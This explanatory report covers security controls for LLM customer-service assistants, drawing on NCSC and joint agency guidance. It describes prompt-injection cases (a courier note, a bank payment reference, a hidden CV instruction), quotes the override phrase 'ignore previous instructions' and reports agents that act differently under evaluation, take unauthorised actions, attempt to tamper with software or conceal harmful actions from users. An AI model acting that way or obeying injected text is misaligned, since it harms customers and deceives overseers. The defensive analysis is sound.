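# Language models in customer service and sales: assurance and access controls

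## How language models are used in customer service and sales

Companies and public bodies use large language models to answer customers' questions, look up their orders, correct their details, pay refunds and recommend products. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text and writes new text one token (usually a word or part of one) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. *AI and cyber security*, written for managers by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2024, says that the training text typically comes from the internet and that nobody can filter all of it. Two of the flaws it lists matter at a service desk: a model can present false statements as facts, and leading questions often sway it.

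Older customer service chatbots work from a script. Staff write the answers in advance, and the software picks one by keyword or by the button the customer presses. An LLM composes its answer on the spot, so it can deal with a question nobody foresaw, however the customer words it. This also means that usually nobody at the company has read the answer before the customer does.

Customers usually deal with a language model through an assistant, a system made up of the model, its instructions, the data it can read and the tools it can use. The organisation that provides the assistant to customers is its operator. Some assistants only answer questions, while others are agents, which choose and carry out actions through their tools with little or no human confirmation at each step.

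### How widely firms use them

The most direct official figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). In April and early May 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses reported having used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year, and 28.2% of those used it for "virtual agents or chat bots". Multiplying these percentages gives about 5% of all businesses, up from about 3% a year earlier. The same calculation gives about 14% for firms with 100 or more employees. The category is broad and could include firms with an old scripted chatbot or a bot that only their own staff use.

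*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a US Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, that about 18% of US firms used AI in some business function. Of those, 52% used it in sales and marketing, or roughly 9% of all firms. That figure includes shopkeepers who use AI to draft advertisements as well as firms whose AI assistants talk to buyers. Only around a tenth of the businesses sampled responded.

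Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. IT-Online's *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (2026) reports that only 7% had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact, although 49% would have been willing to. The share using company chatbots has not measurably changed since 2022, according to IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (2026). Together with the Canadian rise, these findings suggest that businesses have deployed chatbots faster than customers have started using them. Both trends are possible because a small firm that adds a chatbot counts as another business using one, even if the chatbot handles very few conversations.

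These figures don't distinguish assistants that can only quote the returns policy from those that can pay a refund. That difference matters more for security than the number of assistants, and following a single message is the easiest way to see it.

### One message through an assistant

A hypothetical online retailer has an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day. The model can call four tools, which are pieces of ordinary software that look up an order, change a delivery address, issue a refund, and pass the conversation to a member of staff. The retailer would be in a minority, since around 14% of American retail businesses use AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). At this volume, a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand appears ten times a day, or about 3,650 times a year.

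One evening a customer writes that she has moved house since ordering a lamp, and asks whether it can go to her new address.

The assistant's software puts this message into a longer text before sending it to the model. The text begins with the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, which set the tone, the topics to avoid, and rules such as "change an address only before dispatch". A description of each tool follows, with the details that the tool needs. In a step called retrieval, the software then searches the retailer's help pages for passages similar to the customer's question and adds the closest ones, here the policy on delivery changes. The conversation comes last, together with the order number, which the software takes from the customer's logged-in session.

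The model predicts its output from this text one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same message can lead to different output another time. This time the output is a tool call, a short line in a fixed format that names the look-up tool and gives the order number. The customer never sees it. The model has no connection of its own to the order database, so ordinary code recognises the format, queries the database with the retailer's credentials and gets back a record of one £60 lamp, packed but not dispatched, with a courier's note attached. The software adds the record to the text and runs the model again.

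The second run produces a question asking for the full new address, which the customer gives. The third run produces a call to the address tool, and the order system returns a success code. The fourth run produces a message telling her that the lamp will go to the new house. This small request takes four runs of the model and two tool calls, and it changes one record.

A tool call is only a request, so the code that receives it can check whether the lamp has left the warehouse and refuse the change if it has. This check is a deterministic safeguard because nothing the customer or the model writes can alter it. The rule about dispatch in the operator's instructions is a much weaker safeguard, because it is more text for the model to predict from. It makes the right output more likely but does not guarantee it. The closing confirmation is also predicted text, so the model could still have announced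 success if the address tool had failed.

The courier's note comes from outside the company but is in the same text as the company's instructions. If the note contains commands, the model may follow them, an attack called prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner cyber security agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The guidance warns more generally that every component of an agent, whether a tool, an outside data source or a stored memory, widens the area open to attack.

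### Four levels of authority

How much harm a bad output can do depends on what the tools allow. Official documents tend to draw a single line here, between AI that produces answers and AI that acts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, drew it in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), and the six agencies drew much the same one between generative and agentic AI. For an operator one line is too coarse, because correcting a postcode and paying out £500 both count as acting. A scale of four levels fits the work of a service desk better:

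1. Answering general questions. The assistant works from material that any visitor could read, such as opening hours, product pages and the returns policy, and has no access to customer records.
2. Reading one customer's account. It can retrieve that person's orders, address or past complaints and use them in a reply.
3. Changing the account. It can alter what the operator holds on record, for instance a delivery address, a password or a contact number.
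4. Moving money or making a contract. It can pay a refund, take an order, apply a discount or cancel a subscription.

The retailer's look-up tool belongs to the second level, its address tool to the third and its refund tool to the fourth. The tool for passing a conversation to staff gives the assistant no authority over the account, though using it takes up staff time. The assistant has no tool for placing orders, but it can still promise a discount in a reply, and a firm may be responsible for what its assistant promises.

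The scale runs roughly from small harm to large, with exceptions. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct if someone notices before the parcel is dispatched. Disclosing a customer's address to a violent former partner requires only the ability to read the account, and the disclosure cannot be undone. The line between changing an account and moving money is also unclear. If the order were a £900 phone, sending it to a stranger's house would cost the retailer about as much as a false refund.

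An assistant's level depends on the tools it holds, regardless of its instructions. If the retailer connects the refund tool and then writes "never issue refunds" in the system prompt, the assistant still has fourth-level authority, restrained only by that instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine the level of risk the agent can introduce.

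Authority is also separate from autonomy, which is the number of steps an assistant takes before a person reviews its work. An assistant that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve handles money with almost no autonomy, while one that answers general questions overnight without supervision has a lot of autonomy but very little authority. Most current systems seem to have limited authority, limited autonomy or both. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of UK regulators, described current deployments as mostly agents that need close supervision and handle a limited number of steps. The Competition and Markets Authority found in *Agentic AI and consumers* that businesses already use agents to handle service requests and process refunds, but mainly with limited authority in dealings with consumers and frequent escalation to staff.

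In Gartner's survey, 58% of customers who use generative AI had used it to complete a task on their behalf. Gartner analyst Eric Keller told service managers to redesign their systems to carry out tasks, since many company chatbots still mainly answer questions (both reported by IT-Online). The six agencies, however, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving out a retailer's opening hours fits that description, but whether issuing a £60 refund does depends largely on the checks between the model's output and the payment.

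### The parties

Five parties can affect a conversation like the one about the lamp. The retailer is the operator. A model supplier trains the LLM and usually runs it on its own computers. A software vendor sells the product that assembles the long text, stores the conversations and connects the tools. The customer writes the messages. The fifth party is an outsider who takes no part in the conversation but whose words reach the model, such as the courier who typed the note, a marketplace seller who wrote a product description, or a stranger whose email ended up in the customer's file.

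These parties only partly match the roles in official documents. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines "Developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "System Operators", who deploy one, including firms that do so for others under contract. A software vendor can easily be both. A retailer that only buys components is probably a System Operator, and becomes a Developer as well if it adapts the model. The Code also includes "Data Custodians", who control permissions over the data, "End-users", and "Affected Entities", which are people and technologies that need not interact with the system at all. No role covers an outsider as a source of text that the model reads, although the government cited indirect prompt injection as one reason for writing a separate code for AI.

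Attackers can get in through a vendor even when the vendor acts in good faith. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access without a thorough review. An attacker compromises the component and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but many service departments have the elements it describes.

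Under UK consumer law, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied the agent, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The NCSC has argued that developers of models and systems should take responsibility for their customers' security, but this is only a request. The business is still responsible for the behaviour of a model that it did not train and cannot fully inspect.

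### Who issues advice, and whom it binds

Operators in this position can draw on plenty of advice. National cyber security agencies have published it since at least 2023, when the NCSC warned that understanding of LLMs was still "in beta". Three other bodies also come up constantly. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes technical standards. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that publishes risk management frameworks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit network of software security specialists best known for its ranked lists of common weaknesses. Very little of what these organisations publish has legal force of its own.

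| Issuer | Kind of document | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber agencies, such as the NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate | Guidance and warnings | No |
| UK government | Code of practice | No; "shall" marks a requirement only within a voluntary code |
| ETSI | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract requires them |
| NIST | Risk frameworks and technical guidance | Voluntary for private firms, unless a contract requires them |
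| OWASP | Lists of risks and countermeasures | No |
| CMA | Guidance on consumer law | The guidance does not; the law behind it does |

The last row is based partly on a law firm's note, RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The note adds that the guidance still indicates what the regulator will expect when it uses its enforcement powers. Those powers include fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

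The documents also draw on one another. The UK government based its Code on earlier NCSC guidelines, cited OWASP and NIST in support of its principles, and planned from the start for the Code to become an ETSI standard. The same recommendation in four places therefore represents fewer than four independent opinions, and a retailer has to look at the reasons behind it.

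## Treating a language model as experimental software

The NCSC gave its reasons for caution early, when many companies were still planning their first assistants. David C, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, a blog post of 30 August 2023, compared our understanding of language models to software "in beta", a version that a developer releases for trial before finishing it. David C was the agency's technical director for platforms research, and his argument has four premises:

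1. Nobody yet fully understands what LLMs can do, where they are weak and how attackers can exploit them.
2. The market moves quickly, so a model may change behind the interface through which a company uses it, or disappear.
3. An LLM may be inherently unable to tell an instruction from the data that comes with it.
4. Some measures make attacks harder, but none is certain to work.

He concluded that a company building on an LLM should be as careful as it would be with a beta product. The company "might not let that product be involved in making transactions" for a customer, and he hoped it wouldn't fully trust the product yet.

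David C advised caution but did not ban anything, and he counted the NCSC among the organisations that want to explore LLMs and benefit from them. His most practical recommendation was that a company should design its systems so that it can accept the worst outcome of whatever the application has permission to do. The hypothetical retailer would have to consider what happens if its assistant pays every refund that the refund tool allows, regardless of the rules in the system prompt.

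Some of the premises support the conclusion about transactions better than others. Patchy knowledge and a fast-moving market are reasons to be careful with almost any new product, including one that only makes recommendations. Language models' difficulty in telling instructions from data bears directly on transactions, as in David C's example of a bank assistant that follows commands hidden in a payment reference.

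### Gaps in understanding

David C placed LLMs in a "blind spot" between two familiar ideas. People thought of machine learning as software that could tell whether a picture had a cat in it, and of artificial general intelligence as something nobody had built. LLMs are machine learning, but they showed signs of more general abilities that their makers could not explain.

Incomplete understanding is a weak objection by itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain how it works, and every firm relies on staff whose minds it cannot inspect. But aspirin had a long record of results, and the methods for building such a record for LLM agents are still immature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote in May 2026 that tests of an agent's security can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions,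 which in their view makes reliable validation nearly impossible. They also noted that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The premise therefore still held almost three years later, although this is not independent confirmation because the NCSC was one of the partners.

The gap matters less for a narrow task. The retailer can learn a good deal about how its assistant handles ordinary address changes by testing a few thousand of them. But those tests cannot show how the model will respond to a trick that nobody has invented yet, and David C expected people to find weaknesses that the NCSC had not foreseen.

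### Changes by the supplier

A retailer usually uses a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the retailer's software send text to the supplier's computers and get text back. The supplier decides which model produces the reply.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers as a preview in February 2025. In April it announced that it would remove the model from the API on 14 July, so even a company that had built on it from the first day would have less than five months' use. Releasing it as a preview was a warning that it might not last, but companies using it still had to move their prompts to another model and test them again. A model's behaviour can also change while it remains available. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days after users found it excessively flattering and agreeable.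 A similar change to the model behind the retailer's assistant could make the assistant more likely to accept a customer's refund claim, even if the retailer had changed nothing.

All rented software carries some of this risk, but faults are harder to notice with a language model. When a supplier changes a payment service, an incompatible program usually fails with an error message. But a replacement language model accepts the old prompt and produces text as fluent as before. The retailer may learn only from complaints or its own tests that the assistant now offers refunds after the deadline.

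Many suppliers let companies stay on a fixed, dated version of a model. This prevents unannounced changes, but the supplier will still eventually retire that version. A company can also run a model on its own computers for as long as it likes, but then it has to maintain and secure the model itself.

A model can also become unavailable for an afternoon. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes October 2026 advice from cyber agencies of the same five countries, which warned that attackers can use up a company's allowance of tokens, for instance through its public chatbot, and so lock out real users. The agencies suggested spreading work across several suppliers so that a company can switch during an outage. But for a customer assistant, a second supplier means a second model to test, with errors of its own.

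The premise about suppliers is therefore sound, but it mainly supports retesting and having a fallback. On its own, it is a weak reason to keep a model away from payments.

### A beta with no final version

Developers normally finish beta software by fixing the faults that testers report until people can rely on it. David C's "yet" suggests a similar future for LLMs, but in the same post he wrote that prompt injection might be an inherent issue with the technology. If it is, a company that waits for a finished version may never get one.

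By December 2025, David C had dropped the comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argued that developers may never fully fix prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and that they should try to reduce its likelihood and impact. He wrote that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

This is stricter than the 2023 advice because it means planning as though the flaw were permanent. It is also more permissive in one respect, since on this argument a company that can tolerate the remaining risk has no reason to keep the model out of a transaction merely because it is a transaction. The retailer might decide that it can bear the loss from a few false £20 refunds but not from false £500 ones.

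The word "beta" also blurs three judgements that an operator needs to make separately: whether a system is experimental, untrusted or unsafe. A system is experimental until there is enough evidence of how it behaves. A component is untrusted when the software around it checks its output before acting on it. Web developers have long treated data from customers' browsers this way because, although browsers are mature products, the people using them may be hostile. A system is unsafe for a particular use when harm is too likely or too severe to accept.

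After five years of good records, the retailer's assistant would hardly be experimental at changing delivery addresses. The retailer should still treat it as untrusted, because a courier's note could contain a command. The assistant could be safe throughout that period if the order system refuses changes after dispatch and the payment software limits refunds. Even a thoroughly tested assistant would be unsafe from the first day if it had an unlimited refund tool. Much of the NCSC's advice amounts to treating the model as untrusted, and that advice still applies when the technology matures.

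### Better models and wider use

The 2023 post came out nine months after ChatGPT, and the models it described were crude by 2026 standards. Newer models follow instructions more reliably and make fewer obvious mistakes, and businesses now let AI agents process refunds. An operator could reasonably ask whether the post's warning still applies.

Wide use is weaker evidence that these agents are reliable than it looks. The Competition and Markets Authority found that they mostly have limited authority and often pass cases to staff, so the businesses using them are largely following the NCSC's advice. Their experience suggests that restricted assistants can work, but it is little evidence about unrestricted ones. Even a long record with honest customers doesn't show how an assistant would respond to an attacker who spends a week looking for the wording that makes it pay out.

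Better models bring their own risks. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* describes a government-backed safety assessment from July 2026. Across 10 evaluation runs, researchers found 19 instances of AI agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious one, an agent tried and failed to tamper with an open-source software project. The researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

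Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, called the incidents a serious reminder of the risks and said detecting such actions afterwards would not be enough. On 20 August the agency published interim advice, with formal guidance to follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and warned that agents could find weaknesses in the technical controls around them.

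These incidents happened while AI companies and researchers were training or testing highly capable agents. A refund assistant with four tools and no access to the open internet has far fewer ways to go wrong, and the incidents give no reason to expect it to attack anybody. But they count against the idea that more capable models don't need outside controls, since such models may also be better at getting round them.

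### The comparison with staff

Clerks make mistakes and fall for lies. David C suggested testing LLM applications with methods similar to social engineering, the deception criminals use on people. If a company accepts these weaknesses in its staff, it may seem unfair to demand more of software.

Comparing average error rates leaves out the worst case. Suppose that the retailer receives 200 refund requests a day, averaging £60, and that clerks wrongly pay one in 100 of them while the assistant wrongly pays one in 200. The clerks' errors cost £120 a day and the assistant's cost £60. Then somebody posts a message online that makes the assistant pay every time, and 300 people use it overnight. A clerk would probably call a manager after hearing the same odd story five times, but the assistant pays all 300 people. The retailer loses £18,000, as much as the assistant's ordinary errors would cost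 in 300 days.

The figures in that example are invented, but the mechanism is real. Every conversation goes to the same model, so a trick that works once is likely to work again, many times and at any hour. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which sells security software, compared deploying an agent to taking on "a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission".

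The assistant has some advantages over a clerk. Software can record every word and tool call, and code can enforce a refund limit that a persuasive customer might talk a clerk into ignoring.

It is therefore fairer to compare an assistant and its controls with a clerk and theirs. A new clerk usually works with a refund limit, a manager nearby and a record of each payment. If the retailer wouldn't let that clerk pay out £500 alone, it can't justify letting an assistant do so on the grounds that clerks also make mistakes. The controls may need redesigning. The six agencies caution that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and an obvious reason is speed, since a manager who can supervise four clerks cannot read 10,000 conversations a day. Human attention alone is therefore hard to rely on, although *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the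 chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, relays the view that vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable.

### What caution costs

If a clerk whose time costs £15 an hour takes three minutes to check a refund proposed by the assistant, each check costs 75p. Even if the clerk catches every mistake, checking £20 refunds saves money only when more than about one in 27 is wrong. For £500 refunds, the threshold is about one in 667. The calculation leaves out the customer's wait, which weakens the case for checking, and the chance of a mass attack, which strengthens it. It still suggests that human approval of every small refund would often cost more than it saves.

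The NCSC accepts that agents could cut routine work and free people for more valuable tasks. In cyber security, it also sees a danger in adopting them slowly. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, as warning that automated defence might struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, because defenders have to avoid breaking the systems they protect. A retailer rarely faces that pressure. If it leaves the refund tool disconnected for six months, customers wait for a member of staff, as they did before.

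Sometimes a web form can do the job with less risk than a language model. The NCSC's post *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which accompanied the joint guidance and was reprinted in the magazine New Business, asks organisations to consider whether they need AI at all, or could simplify the process, remove it or automate it in a lower-risk way. A customer who has moved house can pick her order from a list and type in the new address, which avoids the risk of someone persuading a language model to do something it shouldn't. The assistant is more useful to customers who can't find the right form or whose problem the form doesn't cover.

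### The joint guidance of May 2026

The advice gained more weight on 1 May 2026, when the six agencies published their joint guidance. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies wrote mainly about agents built on LLMs, covering attacks on them, weaknesses inside them and harm from their own behaviour. The guidance is intended for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry, though the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists the audience for its web page on the guidance as government and large organisations and infrastructure. A medium-sized retailer only partly fits that readership. It would struggle to build some of the recommended measures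 itself, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged request, and would have to look for them in a vendor's product.

The guidance sorts the risks into five categories, shown here with examples from the hypothetical retailer.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity | The look-up tool can open any customer's orders |
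| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only at start-up | An add-on keeps its access to accounts after the retailer has withdrawn permission |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misreads a request or follows an attacker's commands | An assistant with instructions to keep customers satisfied pays refunds to people with no right to them |
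| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents, tools and outside services | The look-up tool fails, the model invents an order status, and the refund tool pays out on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who must answer for it | A customer disputes an address change, and the logs do not show what led to it |

The categories overlap. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies classify this under behaviour, but the agent could delete the logs only because it had permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Removing that permission would prevent such deletions more reliably than teaching the model to recognise suspicious requests.

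In the introduction, the agencies make their best-known recommendation, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the conclusion, however, they tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such actions. Most of the document fits a reading in which an agent may do low-risk work alone and may at most prepare riskier work for a person to approve. An operator who follows the introduction literally would have to keep agents out of riskier work altogether.

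The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. For the retailer, this means customers can still get help when the assistant fails, staff can undo what it did, and a single fault cannot use up the refund budget. These priorities may still be needed after standards mature, because the model may remain unable to separate instructions from data. The word "until", like "beta", can therefore mislead operators into expecting the priorities to lapse.

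The NCSC's accompanying post, dated 15 May, recommends tightly bounded pilots and says an organisation should not deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain. Nobody can fully explain why an LLM produced one output and not another, so a literal reading of "understand" would rule out every LLM. A workable version of the requirement is that the retailer can see which tool the assistant called, what details it passed to the tool and what text it had read beforehand. The post also says that people remain accountable for deploying the agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards and the consequences.

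### Hard cases of "low risk"

The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set no threshold for low risk, monetary or otherwise. Even specialists find this classification difficult. Chismon said researchers still need to work out how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions in cyber defence really are low-risk.

Letting an assistant pay £20 refunds is low-risk only if something outside the model limits how many it can pay. The retailer can absorb the loss from one false refund, though it may struggle to get the money back. But 500 false refunds cost £10,000, and the small size of each refund does not limit their number.

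A change of delivery address is harder to classify, because its risk depends on what is in the parcel and rises sharply once the courier has collected it. The assistant uses the same tool to redirect a lamp still in the warehouse and a phone already in the van, so the retailer cannot give the tool a single risk rating. The order system has to check the order's value and status each time.

The third case involves no tool. Suppose the retailer starts selling painkillers, and a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. The assistant changes no record and moves no money, so it stays at the lowest of the four levels of authority, but a wrong "yes" could lead to serious bleeding, which nobody can reverse. An operator who reads the joint guidance as rules for software that takes actions might not apply it here. However, the agencies do warn of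 significant risk where a role demands consistent accuracy, because developers typically train LLMs to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge.

In cyber defence, according to ITPro, the lowest-risk actions to automate are often those in which the software advises a person without changing the system. That makes sense when the person is a specialist who can judge the advice, but a customer who asks about her bad back is asking because she can't. A retailer could reasonably let its assistant refund her £20 but send her question to a pharmacist.

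## Prompt injection and why it may not be fixable

Prompt injection exploits language models' difficulty in telling instructions from data. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers have largely learned to prevent. In December 2025 David C called the comparison dangerous, because people experienced in web security tend to expect a similar fix.

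### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language in which most business software sends commands to a database. Suppose that the retailer's staff can search for orders by surname, and that the programmer built each command by pasting whatever they type into a fixed sentence. A search for Patel produces this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Patel'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If somebody types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

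`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row and the database returns every customer's orders. Other versions of the attack change records or run the attacker's own code.

A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command separate from the name. The program sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command before it replaces the question mark with the typed text, so the text cannot change the command. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that exact surname and finds nobody. This protection works for any text, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

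Companies were slow to adopt such measures. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. He sees a risk that companies will repeat this with generative AI.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark in a database query, which holds the place of a value so that the database can fix the command before it processes the value. The model receives the operator's instructions, the help page, the courier's note and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence in a single calculation. Suppliers insert markers between the operator's text and the customer's, and train the model to give the operator's text more weight, but this creates only a tendency, which unusual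 wording can overcome.

Customer service work also makes it difficult to separate instructions from data cleanly. When a customer writes "please send it to my new address", the assistant should do what she asks, even though the text comes from a stranger. A help page that tells staff to request an order number before accepting a return is retrieved data, and the retailer wants the assistant to follow it too. A programmer can decide in advance which parts of an SQL query are commands, but whether the assistant should obey a sentence in ordinary language depends on who wrote it and what the company would have wanted.

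In direct prompt injection, the attacker types commands into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in material that the assistant reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in his CV with an instruction to approve him for interview.

For an operator, direct and indirect prompt injection differ mainly in whose permissions the attacker can use. A customer who attacks the assistant directly can reach only her own account, as long as ordinary code ties the assistant's tools to her login. An outsider who plants instructions in a text can use the permissions of any customer or employee whose request leads the assistant to read it.

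### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described borrowed authority long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept statistics, which also held Tymshare's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging notes, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it replaced the billing records with the debugging notes.

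Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who had started it, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user supplies a capability for the file that is to receive his notes, and a user with no right to change the billing file has no capability for it.

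The retailer's assistant could have the same flaw as the compiler. If its look-up tool accepts any order number and searches with the retailer's credentials, a customer can enter someone else's order number and read the result. Hardy's solution still works here, because code can restrict the tool to the logged-in customer's orders.

David C argues that an LLM is an "inherently confusable deputy", which capabilities cannot fully protect. A programmer writing ordinary code can know whom each line acts for and attach the right permission to it. A model produces each tool call from all the text before it, and the call does not show whether the customer's message or a courier's note led to it. Capabilities can therefore limit which accounts and tools the assistant reaches, but cannot ensure that it uses a permission for the person who granted it.

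The view that prompt injection may not be fixable is a judgement about the technology, not a mathematical proof, and research continues. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI shared David C's doubts in December 2025, conceding that developers may never fully solve the problem. The article's headline shows that opinions differ.

### A question to a bank's assistant

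In the NCSC's best-known illustration, from the 2023 post, David C imagined a bank whose assistant answers customers' questions and carries out their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with commands hidden in its reference. When the customer later asks, "am I spending more this month?", the assistant goes through her transactions, reads the reference and follows the commands, transferring her money to the attacker.

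The customer did nothing careless, and the attacker never had access to her account. Ordinary software could have intervened at each step.

| Step | Control outside the model | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text enters the account | The payment system accepts only short references | Makes commands harder to fit in, but honest payers need some free text |
| The customer asks about her spending | Software opens a read-only session with no transfer tool | Software must choose the session before the model reads any transactions |
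| The assistant reads her transactions | Code adds up each month's spending and gives the model only the totals | No use for questions about who paid her, or for what |
| The model requests a transfer | The payment system refuses to pay anyone whom she has not set up as a payee herself | An existing payee could still receive a payment she did not want |
| The money leaves | The bank's app shows the payee and amount and waits for her to confirm | She has to read the screen |

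The read-only session and the monthly totals are the strongest controls for this question because neither depends on anybody recognising an attack. She asked about amounts and dates, so the assistant needed neither the reference nor the transfer tool. David C quoted a more general rule in 2025, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, for as long as it is processing that text.

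The confirmation screen helps only if ordinary code fills it in from the transfer itself, because a misled model could describe the payment falsely or omit it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers generally had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the assistant's final reply. They succeeded against all 13 models. After such an attack, the bank's customer might read only that her spending was up by 4%.

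A bank that already checks new payees and asks for confirmation would probably stop this attack, unless it lets the assistant's transfers bypass those checks.

At the retailer, the courier's note corresponds to the payment reference. When a customer asks where her lamp is, the look-up tool could return "packed, not dispatched" without the note. The address tool could accept only an address she has typed into a form on her account page. A command in the note would then not reach the model, and even a misled model could not change the address to one she had not entered.

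### Partial defences

Developers also try to make models harder to confuse. One method is to mark outside text, for instance by enclosing it in tags. David C notes that Microsoft found marking can make injection harder. But the tags are part of the text, so they help only as far as the model has learned to treat tagged text differently.

Another method is to train the model to rank instructions, so that it follows the operator's instructions over any conflicting ones in the data. The competition suggests that training matters a great deal. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its score on a difficult science test did, so a retailer cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. Attacks on even the most resistant model succeeded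 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest defence, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. They also block honest customers. A filter for "ignore previous instructions" may well match loosely enough to block someone who writes "please ignore my previous message, I've found the receipt". Detectors trained on many examples do better than fixed lists, and some of the figures below include them.

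Attackers have adapted to and defeated many published defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero. David C advises buyers to beware of any product marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

### Attack success rates in 2026

An attack success rate is usually the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. One source of rates outside the developers is a competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with several AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, agents used tools in areas such as online shopping and finance, and the attacker's text appeared in fields such as a message or a review. This setting resembles a retailer's assistant and was the most vulnerable overall.

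Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed recent figures in September 2026. They appear in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model. Some of the tests use Shade, an attacking program that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses.

| Test | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 people and about 272,000 attempts; attackers saw the conversation and knew which action they had to cause | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model; 4.8% across all tool-use scenarios |
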